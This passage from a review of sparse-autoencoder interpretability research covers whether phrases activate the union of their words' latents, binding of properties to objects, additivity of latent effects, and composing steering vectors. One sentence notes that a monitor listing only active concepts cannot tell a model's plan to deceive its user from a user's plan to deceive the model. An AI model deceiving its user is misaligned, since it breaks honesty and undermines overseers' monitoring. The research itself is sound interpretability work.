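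In the set-based account, subtracting "coloured" from "red" leaves an odd remainder, "red or colourless". This isn't itself a colour, but the things that are both coloured and "red or colourless" are exactly the red things. A latent could respond to such a set, since SAE training doesn't require latents to have natural names. But being able to do the subtraction doesn't make the remainder a concept that anybody has. The same is true of vectors, since one can always be subtracted from another whether or not the result corresponds to a concept.

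Grindrod considers how supporters of meaningful parts could reply. They could say that philosophers may have failed to find definitions because they looked for parts that are simply present or absent, while features contribute by degree. They could also point out that SAEs find their units in huge amounts of text without anyone deciding in advance what the parts should be. Grindrod thinks the latents found so far don't support this view, and prefers to treat them as further items alongside words, with meanings that depend on their similarity to one another. He reports Smith's related criticism that the usual methods miss relations between latents, including the possibility that some are composites of others. Meta-SAEs and lattices recover some of these relations after training, so this criticism applies mainly to treating latents as a flat list.

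All of this is compatible with features being real parts of a network's computation. The best evidence that they are is the experiment on "short". The "starts with S" component of the "short" latent accounted for that latent's effect on the model's spelling, even though the SAE had combined the component with something else. A linear classifier trained on many different words had found the same direction, so it wasn't specific to "short".

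This defence supports the network's features rather than the latents that an SAE happens to find. Its evidence also comes from spelling, where researchers know the right answer and can train a classifier to find the feature's direction. For most concepts, they have no such classifier to check the latents against. If a researcher with only the SAE switched off its "starts with S" latent to test whether the model needs that feature to spell "short", they would find no effect, because the latent was already inactive.

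## Whether a phrase activates the features of its words

People who monitor or steer a language model usually learn what a latent responds to from examples, then expect it to respond in new phrases too. Bolik and colleagues tested this expectation on nouns with adjectives in front of them. They predicted that "yellow shovel" would keep the latents that "shovel" activates and add the ones for yellow. Writing $S$ for an active set:

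$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

The prediction does not account for activation strength. A latent whose activation falls from 8 to 2 stays in the set, while one whose activation falls from 0.1 to 0 drops out.

### A setting where the union works

Bolik and colleagues first checked whether SAEs can behave this way. They made artificial 50-dimensional activation vectors from 10, 50 or 100 features with nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature was present in a fifth of the vectors, independently of the others, and each vector was the sum of its features' directions. They trained SAEs on 15 million of these vectors, then fed in single features, followed by pairs. They compared each pair's active set with the union of its two features' active sets.

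They used three scores. Recall is the share of the union that the pair activates, precision is the share of the pair's active latents that belong to the union, and Jaccard similarity is the overlap measure from their typicality experiment. All three were usually between 0.8 and 1, and wide SAEs did best. When there were only ten features, narrow SAEs had lower recall but precision near 1, so pairs failed to activate some expected latents but rarely activated unexpected ones. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the union failed to predict a pair's latents when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were features, but it generally worked once the two numbers were similar.

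The encoder's cut-off therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a phrase from activating the union of its words' features. But the artificial data are easier to encode than language. The researchers built every vector as a sum, and no feature implies another, so the data lack the hierarchies that cause absorption. Any two features also occur together in about 4% of the training vectors, whereas words such as "yellow" and "shovel" rarely occur together in a sentence.

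### Adding adjectives to 200 nouns

For the test on language models, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and put up to five adjectives in front of each, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They placed every phrase in the frame "This is a ..." and recorded the latents active on the noun itself. The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active once the adjectives are there:

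$$R = \frac{|S(\text{shovel}) \setminus S(\text{yellow shovel})|}{|S(\text{shovel})|}$$

Suppose "shovel" alone activates ten latents and "yellow" activates five others. In "yellow shovel", the noun activates six of its original ten latents and all five of the latents for "yellow".

| Measure | Perfect union | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on the noun in "yellow shovel" | 15 | 11 |
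| Lost-latent rate | 0% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Jaccard similarity to "shovel" alone | 10/15 = 0.67 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity to the expected union | 1 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

A low overlap with the bare noun isn't enough to refute the prediction. Even a perfect union lowers that overlap because it adds latents, as the third row shows.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents in Gemma 3 270M, and similar shares in the other models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. With one adjective, the share lost rose from the early layers to around 50% in the deep ones. Using all five adjectives added roughly 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, but when Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the next longer one, they found that later adjectives still removed some latents.

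These rates test only half of the prediction. They show that shovel latents disappear, but not whether yellow latents appear on the noun.

### SAEs that cannot pass

Some of the SAEs would have failed no matter how the network represents phrases. The GPT-2 SAEs have a top-k design, which allows only $k$ active latents on each token. Suppose $k$ is 32 and "shovel" is a single token with 32 active latents. If eight yellow latents become active, eight shovel latents must drop out, a loss of 25% even if the network's vector for the phrase is a perfect sum. Latents can also drop out without any change of topic because, as *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out, a small change in the scores can alter which latents are among the top $k$.

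The SAEs for Gemma also lost latents. They are a fairer test because each latent has its own threshold, so the number of active latents can grow when a phrase adds information.

### Earlier layers and near misses

Bolik and colleagues checked whether lost latents had been active earlier in the computation by applying the SAE for the layer where the loss occurred to the vectors from all earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself, and fewer had been in the early and late layers. The share was about 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 80% in Mistral 7B, for which SAEs exist at only a few layers.

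So the model may represent "shovel" in the expected way at first and then convert it into something else. The evidence is indirect, because an SAE is trained on the vectors of one layer and its latents may respond to different things in another. A deep layer also has more layers before it, so its latents have more chances to be active earlier by coincidence. A useful baseline would be how often latents that "shovel" never activated are also active in earlier layers. Even in the middle layers, about 40% of the lost latents hadn't been active in earlier layers.

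Bolik and colleagues also looked at the lost latents' scores before thresholding. They counted a score as near zero if it was within the latent's threshold of zero, and as negative if it was further below zero. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were negative. In the middle layers, roughly half of all lost latents (0.6 × 0.8) had been active earlier and were near zero on the noun. For these, the adjective seems to have left little of the latent's direction in the vector, without adding much in the opposite direction.

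The result doesn't show that most losses are small changes that happen to cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. A latent that falls from 1.1 to 0.9 has hardly changed, while one that falls from 8 to 0.9 has lost most of its score, yet both end up just below the threshold. Telling these cases apart would also require each latent's score on the bare noun.

The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. In Mistral, almost all of the previously active lost latents had negative scores, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern. Mistral's result may come partly from the definition of "near zero". Its SAEs have no learned thresholds, so Bolik and colleagues counted only scores within 0.1 of zero as near zero. A score of −0.5 would therefore count as negative even if typical activations were much larger.

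### Interference and absorption

The directions for "yellow" and "shovel" may overlap in a way that lowers the scores of some shovel latents. Bolik and colleagues tested how much of the loss such interference could explain by adding random mixtures of latent directions to the noun's vector. In Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts of each direction caused losses about as large as the real ones in some early and middle layers. But only the real losses increased with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the simulated losses were high even for mixtures with only negative amounts, although the real losses were similar in all the models. Bolik and colleagues concluded that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

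The simulation probably exaggerates the effect one adjective can have. The added mixture had the same length as the noun's vector. The comparison across layers also combined 1,500 latents, while even the least sparse Gemma SAEs are designed to average at most about 150 active latents per token.

Absorption may also be a cause, since a latent for a specific kind of shovel could activate in place of a general one. The SAEs for Gemma have a Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption, so phrases should lose noticeably fewer latents in them if absorption is the main cause. These SAEs showed the same trends as the others. However, this comparison is weak because the SAEs with other designs belong to other language models, and Matryoshka training doesn't eliminate absorption. A more direct test would compare common phrases with rare ones in the same SAE. An SAE is more likely to have a special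 latent for "red wine" than for "yellow shovel", so absorption should make the common phrase lose more latents.

### The missing control

Adding "yellow" also moves "shovel" later in the sentence and separates it from "a". A latent that responds to nouns right after an article should then drop out, whether or not the model still represents a shovel. It would drop out only once, when the first adjective is added, which fits the finding that the first adjective usually has the largest effect. Latents do track neighbouring words. One of the four that Grindrod discussed for the word "growing" responds to words that tend to come before "me", "myself" or "I".

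Bolik and colleagues report weak evidence in the same direction. Automatically written labels predicted the activity of lost latents slightly less well than that of latents that stayed active. They suggest that lost latents may depend more on context, or relate more to what the model does next than to anything easy to name in the text.

A control with neutral words would separate the effect of an adjective's meaning from the effect of adding any word. "This is obviously a shovel" adds a word without describing the shovel, and "This is a certain shovel" replaces the adjective with a word that has almost no meaning. Bolik and colleagues did not run this control. If "certain" removed as many latents as "yellow" does, the losses would show that latents are sensitive to neighbouring words, but would reveal little about how a model combines a colour with an object. If "certain" removed only a few,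 the meaning of "yellow" would be the likely cause of the losses it produces. The union prediction fails either way, because it requires the shovel latents to stay active.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026). Mei and Ma changed 1,000 prompts without changing the request, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the prompt in a different format or editing the punctuation. They measured activations at an unchanged part of the prompt, using 27 SAEs for eight language models. Some latents consistently rose or fell. On new variants of the same changes, the latents they had selected moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for a random selection from the same pool. Added context and new formats had stronger effects than small local edits in all 27 SAEs.

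So latents on the same words can change reliably even when the request stays the same. Mei and Ma measured the size of changes in selected latents, not the share of latents that drop out, so we can't subtract their result from the 20% to 60% loss. But their result makes it likely that some of that loss is unrelated to "yellow".

### Solitary penguins again

People judge "Solitary penguins live in cold climates" less likely to be true than "Penguins live in cold climates." The loss of latents resembles this effect, because in both cases a modifier weakens something the noun contributes, even when the modifier seems unrelated to it.

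Losing a latent only partly resembles the drop in people's ratings. People lowered their ratings by degrees, and they nearly always agreed that an uncomfortable handmade sofa is a sofa. A lost latent leaves the active set completely, but Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether the model then becomes less certain that a yellow shovel is a shovel, or that it has a handle. Another difference is that people rated properties of penguins, whereas a latent may respond to grammar or to the next word. A closer comparison would ask a model how likely shovels and yellow shovels are to have handles, and check whether the answer is lower for yellow shovels when latents related to handles drop out.

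### Red squares and blue circles

Even a model that passed the union test perfectly would still need a way to represent which property belongs to which object. A union, like a sum, doesn't record this, so "a red square and a blue circle" gives the same union as "a blue square and a red circle". It also loses roles, such as which animal is on top in Wattenberg and Viégas's example of a duck sitting on a capybara. Researchers call the task of representing such pairings the binding problem.

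A union can avoid part of this problem if each object has its own token. If "square" activates the latents for red and square, and "circle" activates those for blue and circle, the two sets of active latents show which color goes with which shape. Pooling the latents of several tokens loses this information, as does representing both objects with one token.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this difference in DINOv2. They showed it images with 18 coloured shapes each, and separated information about which colours and shapes are present (the features, $F$) from information about which combinations are present (the objects, $O$). For a representation $Z$, the binding information beyond the features is

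$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. Knowing the colours and shapes in an image left about 33 bits of uncertainty about the objects. The model has one token that summarises the whole image, and a small neural network could recover 42% of the missing information from it. A linear probe recovered only 0.8%. From the tokens for separate parts of the image, a probe that could choose where to look recovered 94%.

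The linear probe's failure matters for SAEs because an SAE latent is also a weighted sum followed by a cut-off. If no weighted sum can detect a red square in the summary token, no single latent can either, even though the information is there. Huang and colleagues note that their probes show what information someone could read from the vectors, but not whether the model uses it.

### Codes that keep pairs together

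One solution is to store a number for every possible pairing.

| Pairing | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red and square | 1 | 0 |
| Red and circle | 0 | 1 |
| Blue and square | 0 | 1 |
| Blue and circle | 1 | 0 |

Each colour and each shape has a total of 1 in both columns. A union records only these totals, so it takes the four separate numbers to distinguish the two scenes. A tensor product representation works this way, but with vectors. It multiplies every entry of the vector for one item (the filler) by every entry of the vector for its position or partner (the role), then adds the results for all the pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the sequence 2, 1, 7 as an example. A plain set of numbers can't distinguish it from 2, 7, 1, but pairing each number with its position can. The code is compositional, since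 fixed arithmetic determines the whole from the parts, but it needs a lot of space. With 1,000 features there are a million ordered pairs, and many would be too rare for an SAE to learn.

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a cheaper method, which transforms one of the vectors before adding it:

$$x_{\text{yellow shovel}} = x_{\text{shovel}} + A\,x_{\text{yellow}}$$

The matrix $A$ turns the direction for yellow into a new direction, which one could read as "described as yellow". Swapping the two words now gives a different vector. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn two latents for yellow, one for each direction. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features and stress that they don't know how often real networks produce them.

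If networks do work this way, even a network that composes perfectly would not activate the union of a phrase's word latents. On "shovel", the echo of the "yellow" latent would be active instead of the latent itself. A researcher would need to know how the network transforms adjectives before predicting which latents a phrase should activate.

### How language models keep track of pairs

Language models seem to solve the binding problem partly by referring to words instead of describing them. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They copied activations from one prompt into another and saw how the answers changed. Earlier work suggested that a model finds the position of the clause about pie and retrieves the name there. With 20 clauses, this explanation held for those at the beginning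 and end of the list, but for those in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour. The models also looked up the word paired with the one in the question, and used direct pointers to the answer. A combination of the three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

A list of latents with labels such as "dessert" may leave out a position or a pointer, because neither is a property of Ann or of pie. Binding also seems harder when several pairs share a token. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models represent several entities on one token. The models it examined in detail, which were not the most advanced, struggled with a task that probably requires storing several pairings on one token, but newer models could do it.

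Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence, in *A Bag of Concepts?*, that a list of concepts can lose information that the model keeps. They used sentences that contain the same people and actions but swap who does what to whom. They gave each word in the vocabulary a direction, chosen because adding it tends to make the model produce that word, rather than using an SAE. They then rebuilt each activation vector from its most active word directions, which gives something close to a list of the active concepts.

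In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the full vector who had acted on whom. The probe did worse on the rebuilt vector than on a random part of the original with the same number of dimensions. Removing the ten most active word directions selectively damaged the model's own answers about roles in only one of the three models. According to Dawlah and colleagues, a monitor that lists only active concepts can't distinguish a model's plan to deceive its user from a user's plan to deceive the model, because both plans involve the same concepts.

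## Whether the effects of several features add up

A researcher who has correctly identified the active latents still has to work out what they do together. The usual shortcut is to switch latents off one at a time, record how much the output changes each time, and add up the changes. This ignores any interactions between latents. Ma and colleagues measured how much of the combined effect this sum leaves out for groups of 16 latents.

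### Keeping some latents and removing others

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 SAE latents with the highest activations on one token at one layer. They removed some of these latents and ran the remaining layers of the model. They left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives exactly the original activation. They then recorded one number, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word.

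Sixteen latents have 65,536 possible subsets, so they sampled 384 for each prompt. They used 256 of these to fit a sum of single effects:

$$a_1(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents they kept and $\theta_i$ is the effect of latent $i$. They tested the fit on the other 128 subsets. If $g(S)$ is the number they recorded, the SAE additivity residual is the share of its variance that the best sum leaves unexplained:

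$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a_1(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]}$$

A residual of 0.05 means that the sum of the single effects explains 95% of the variance. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same measure, computed after adding a term to the fit for each of the 120 pairs.

### A perfect AND gate looks two-thirds additive

Suppose there are only two latents, "yellow" and "shovel", and all four subsets are equally likely. The table shows the output for a plain sum and for three logical rules. XOR gives 1 when exactly one latent is present.

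| Latents kept | Sum | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "yellow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "shovel" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Mean squared error of the best sum | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

For AND, the best-fitting sum starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each latent present. It predicts −0.25 with neither latent, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both, so it is off by 0.25 every time. It still explains two thirds of the variance, because the output is higher on average when either latent is present. Only XOR, where neither latent raises the average output, looks completely non-additive.

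In a larger group, an AND gate is even harder to detect. Suppose two of 16 latents feed a perfect AND gate, and each of the other 14 adds 1 to the output on its own. The residual is then only 1.7%, so a low residual doesn't rule out a logical rule such as AND.

A small residual doesn't mean that interactions are weak. If two latents each add 1 to the output but together add only 1.5, their joint effect is a quarter less than the sum, yet an additive fit leaves only about 5% of the variance unexplained.

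Interactions between latents also distort the fit less than they distort the researcher's shortcut. Each $\theta_i$ averages over many combinations of the other latents, whereas the shortcut removes one latent and keeps all the others. With an AND gate, removing either latent lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, but the shortcut predicts that removing both will lower it by 2.

### Small residuals, but never zero

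Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the median residual was above zero in all of them. When they replaced the rest of the model with a weighted sum, for which the residual should be zero, they got values around $10^{-13}$, so the method doesn't create interactions by itself.

Their main comparison covers six tasks in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Median residuals ranged from 1.5% for indirect object identification in Mistral to 8.2% for choosing "he" or "she" in Llama. In all three models, copying a name and making a verb agree with its subject were more additive than recalling a fact. By this measure, sums describe the joint effects of active latents quite well, although residuals of this size are still consistent with the hidden AND gate and the 25% shortfall described above.

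An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even if the effects of its latents don't add up. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error barely predicted how often the fitted sum got the direction of an effect wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. The additivity residual predicted it better, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

The residuals also depend on the size of the intervention. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is expected, because almost any smooth function is close to a weighted sum over a small enough range. Larger groups of latents are less additive. On a task of choosing the greater of two numbers, the residual in Gemma 3 1B rose from 4.6% with six latents to 8.7% with 20.

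### Compared with random directions

To test whether any way of dividing up the same activation would give small residuals, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. These mixtures are rotations that cover the same 16 dimensions and have the same total, so only how the activation is divided changes.

The SAE's latents had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task. The gap was sometimes large (2.2% against 12.0% for verb agreement in Mistral) and sometimes negligible (6.5% against 6.6% for number comparison, also in Mistral).

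This is a weak baseline, because a rotation can create interactions where there were none. Suppose the output depends on a single latent, and is 1 if at least half of that latent's contribution is present and 0 otherwise. The experiment keeps or removes the whole latent, so an additive fit has zero residual despite the cut-off. A rotation might divide the latent among three pieces that carry two thirds, two thirds and minus one third of it. The output then depends on which pieces are present together, and the best additive fit leaves 25% of the variance unexplained.

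The SAE could therefore do better simply because each task depends on only a few of its latents. In that case, its better performance would not show that many latents combine by addition. A stronger test would compare SAEs with other methods that also concentrate the effect in a few directions.

### What pairs add

Researchers often care less about exact effects than about which combination of latents works best. Ma and colleagues therefore ranked the held-out subsets by predicted output and compared this order with the actual one, using the same rank correlation as in the typicality studies. The correlation averaged 0.978 for the plain sum. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task. The subset with the highest predicted output fell short of the best one by an average of 2.7% of the range of outputs with the plain sum, and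 by 0.5% with pairs.

A fit with 137 coefficients has an advantage over one with 17, regardless of what the extra coefficients represent. To control for this, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three. Pairs gave better rankings in every setting, so two-way interactions account for much of what the sum of individual effects leaves out.

### Layers, tokens and attention

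The small residuals in the main comparison come from layers about two thirds of the way through the models or later. In the earliest layers Ma and colleagues tested, sums left between 11% and 32% of the variance unexplained. In GPT-2, the residual for copying a name fell from 30% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10.

Later latents may be easier to combine, but effects at a late layer have less computation left in which to interact. Residuals also fell for the random rotations in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that the shorter remaining computation explains part of the trend. The trend didn't hold for copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 20% at the earliest layer to 26% at the latest.

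One source of interactions is attention, which decides how much one token takes from another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate from a model's weights how a latent changes the queries and keys of the next layer. Suppose one latent, with activation $a$, adds $a\,u$ to the query $q$, and a latent on another token, with activation $b$, adds $b\,v$ to the key $k$. Ignoring the rescaling of vectors between layers, the attention score becomes

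$$(q + a\,u)\cdot(k + b\,v) = q\cdot k + a\,(u\cdot k) + b\,(q\cdot v) + ab\,(u\cdot v)$$

The last term is an interaction, because it disappears if either latent is inactive. It is also graded, since it grows with both activations.

Liu and Deng removed latents one at a time, so their experiments don't show how large this term is in practice. Ma and colleagues changed all 16 latents on the same token, so their experiments don't show how large it is for latents on different words. In "yellow shovel", for example, the colour latents on "yellow" and the object latents on "shovel" could interact through attention without affecting any of the residuals above.

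They also studied only latents that the prompt had already activated, mostly by removing them. Steering, by contrast, usually turns up latents that may be weak or absent.

### Adding directions from outside

For steering, Ma and colleagues used 16 latents from an earlier method. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, find the latent in each layer whose activation correlates best with correct answers. They then add that latent's direction to the model's activations, scaled by its average activation on correct answers.

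Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of these directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each combination by the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

| Fit | Variance unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single effects | 64% | 0.587 |
| With pairs | 39% | 0.779 |

Summing individual effects predicts the combined effect much less accurately for steering directions than for latents already present. Testing 16 directions one by one doesn't reliably show which combination will work best, and even testing every pair leaves considerable uncertainty.

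The two experiments aren't directly comparable, however. The steering directions are added at 16 different layers, so an early one changes the activations to which later ones are added. The outcome measure also differs, because accuracy depends only on whether the right option scores highest. Suppose the right option trails by 1.5 points, and each of two directions raises its score by 1. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but both together correct it. Their effects on the score add exactly, while their effect on accuracy is a logical AND. Part of the 64% may come from this final cut-off, as when a graded similarity score leads to a yes-or-no judgment about membership.

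Fitting error also accounts for some of the unexplained variance. In law questions, adding pairs raised the residual from 77% to 93%, which couldn't have happened if the researchers had estimated the pair effects accurately. Pairs made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects but greatly improved it in others, such as chemistry (from 0.32 to 0.71). The abstract claims benefits from pairs on five benchmarks, but the paper, a preprint, gives steering results only for MMLU-Pro.

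Cho and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, using one latent per layer beat using the single best latent on five of eight tasks. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, the single latent left the score unchanged at 46.6%, while the full set raised it to 73.8%. This improvement isn't evidence that the latents' effects add up, because the other latents might each have contributed a little or might have worked only together.

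If the latents' effects added up, removing latents that don't help on their own should never lower the score. On the same refusal test, a version that kept only the individually helpful latents scored 66.1%, lower than the full set's score. But this version's scores varied by about 20 points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When steering directions get in each other's way

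Other researchers compute steering vectors without SAEs. They average a model's activations on texts with some property, subtract the average for texts without it, and add the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. Adding several vectors at once has had mixed results.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. They combined up to four at a time in two models, using four methods. With every method, the traits became noticeably weaker as they added vectors. Two of the methods average the vectors, which can weaken each trait even if the effects add, but the traits also weakened with the two methods that don't average.

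Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they combined a vector that switches the answer to another language with one that shortens answers. They judged a combination successful if the answers were in the right language, shorter than usual and still relevant. By this standard, plain addition worked when each vector was added at the layer where it was most effective alone. It became less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors point in more similar directions. The researchers didn't test whether the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects, and a combination can meet all three criteria even if its effect is well below that sum.

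Overlap between feature directions can explain some failures to add up, even when the features don't interact. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" at one layer, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If all the vectors have length one, adding "concise" and "expert" to an activation moves it only 0.55 along each direction, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" moves it 1.46 along each.

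The effects could still be additive in both cases. If the "concise" vector makes answers less expert when used alone, someone who had measured that side effect would predict the weaker result by addition. The result is unexpected when researchers measure only the effect each vector is named for. Vectors also differ in length, so a long one can dominate the sum unless the researcher rescales it.

The total size of the change matters too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a small experiment on suppressing three latents in pairs. With each latent suppressed at a strength of 500, most pairs left recipes and instructions for tyres readable, but every pair ruined an explanation of how an engine works. Suppressing any one of the three alone at a strength of 1,000 ruined the same explanation, so the pairs may have done so because the total suppression was too large,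 not because particular latents interacted.

### Building interactions into the decoder

An ordinary SAE can only add its latents together, so whatever the network does with combinations has to appear as more latents or as error. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of activations to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, e_{ij} + (\text{terms for groups of three})$$

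Each $e_{ij}$ is a direction that appears in the reconstruction only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $\lambda_2$ scales the pairs' total contribution. The product $f_i f_j$ is a graded AND, like the product rule in fuzzy logic. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds all their directions from a small set of shared products, typically 64, instead of learning each direction separately.

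In the paper's main example, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are both active on "Starbucks", and their product supplies a direction for the company. Without a separate "Starbucks" latent, a plain SAE could only add the two latents, and the sum can't distinguish the company from a text about stars and coffee. This is close to the choice between one "blue square" latent and separate latents for colour and shape, except that "Starbucks" means something its parts don't.

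If activations contained much structure of this kind, PolySAE's extra terms should make reconstruction more accurate. Across 12 comparisons, in models with up to 2 billion parameters, reconstruction error fell slightly in three, stayed the same in two and rose slightly in seven. These results give little reason to think that a sum misses a large part of the activation. They don't show that interactions are rare, because PolySAE also constrains its directions, which could reduce accuracy as much as the extra terms improve it.

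PolySAE most clearly improved individual latents. When Koromilas and colleagues classified texts using the single best latent, PolySAE's latents scored about 8 points higher on average than ordinary ones on a 100-point scale. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, the gain was between 0.7 and 4.7 points. The researchers suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent with a clearer meaning.

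The products themselves are harder to interpret. Among the 10,000 most active latents in GPT-2's PolySAE, fewer than 1% of the 50 million pairs had more than a negligible interaction. A language model assessed 70,000 of these pairs and judged the product to be a very good match for the concept expected from the two latents in 12% of them. Interaction strength was almost unrelated to how often two latents occur together (correlation 0.06), so the products aren't just a record of common word pairs.

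Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 by adding $d_i + d_j$, the plain sum of two single directions. For instance, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone pipeline. They claim that the interaction directions steer the model towards the combined concept, but this sum leaves out the interaction direction $e_{ij}$. PolySAE's sums worked better than those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts, which is evidence that its single directions are better. The experiment also produced a combined concept by adding two directions from outside, without any explicit interaction term.

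Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looks for feature interactions in the errors of an SAE. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its active latents. The second model has a linear part, a weighted sum of the latents, and a part made of products of pairs of latents. The two parts together reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part and 4.5% from the products.

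Training everything at once gave similar results. Claflin replaced the network's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. He interprets the products as evidence that networks store features separately from information about how they combine. His figures also support a simpler interpretation, in which most of what the SAE missed was additive and the products mainly duplicated the linear part's contribution.

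To show that the products affect behaviour, Claflin fixed one of the units derived from them at different values and measured the effect on four groups of words (formal or casual, crossed with emotional or neutral). The effects of formality and emotion didn't simply add when the unit was at −4 times its normal value (p = 0.027), +4 times (p = 0.040) or zero (p = 0.026). The interaction is hard to attribute to the unit, since it was similarly significant with the unit switched off. Formality and emotion were also properties of the output words in this test. Claflin didn't turn up a "formal" latent and an "emotional" latent separately and together, so the result doesn't measure whether the effects of two such latents add.

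## Logical gates and weighted evidence in circuits

Sums leave out interactions, which even a single neuron can produce, as in the earlier yellow shovel example. Suppose a neuron of the same kind in an image model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is the input for wheels and $b$ is the input for car windows.

| Wheels ($a$) | Windows ($b$) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
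| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron acts as an AND gate when its inputs are 0 or 1, but it weighs evidence when they are graded. Clear wheels and faint windows then produce a weak response, and a very strong wheel signal produces a full response even without windows. The weights are the same in every case, so whether they implement a rule depends on the inputs that the rest of the network supplies.

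For inputs between 0 and 1, the formula is a standard rule for AND in fuzzy logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. The matching rule for OR adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1. Unlike Zadeh's rules, this pair always gives a contradiction degree 0. An object that is an apple to degree 0.5 is "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and "an apple or not an apple" to degree 1. But the AND rule uses only the two degrees, which are also 0.5 and 0.5 for "an apple and an apple", so it gives that degree 0 too. Any rule that uses only the two degrees must likewise give both phrases the same result. Activations can also exceed 1, and there the formula is no longer a fuzzy rule, because degrees of membership can't exceed 1.

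A strict gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are at least 1, would match this neuron in every experiment that just switches inputs on and off. The two differ in the last two rows of the table. Evidence for gates in real networks therefore depends on which input strengths researchers tested.

### Wheels, windows and dog heads

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported finding AND, OR and XOR in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron that responds to cars is weighted towards wheels in the lower part of the region it covers and windows in the upper part. These weights could belong to an AND neuron that requires both wheels and windows, or to one that adds up evidence for a car and can respond without windows if the wheels are clear enough.

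Another circuit recognises dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to either direction. In a simplified version, with $L$ and $R$ for the evidence on each side, the result is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(L - R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L) = |L - R|$$

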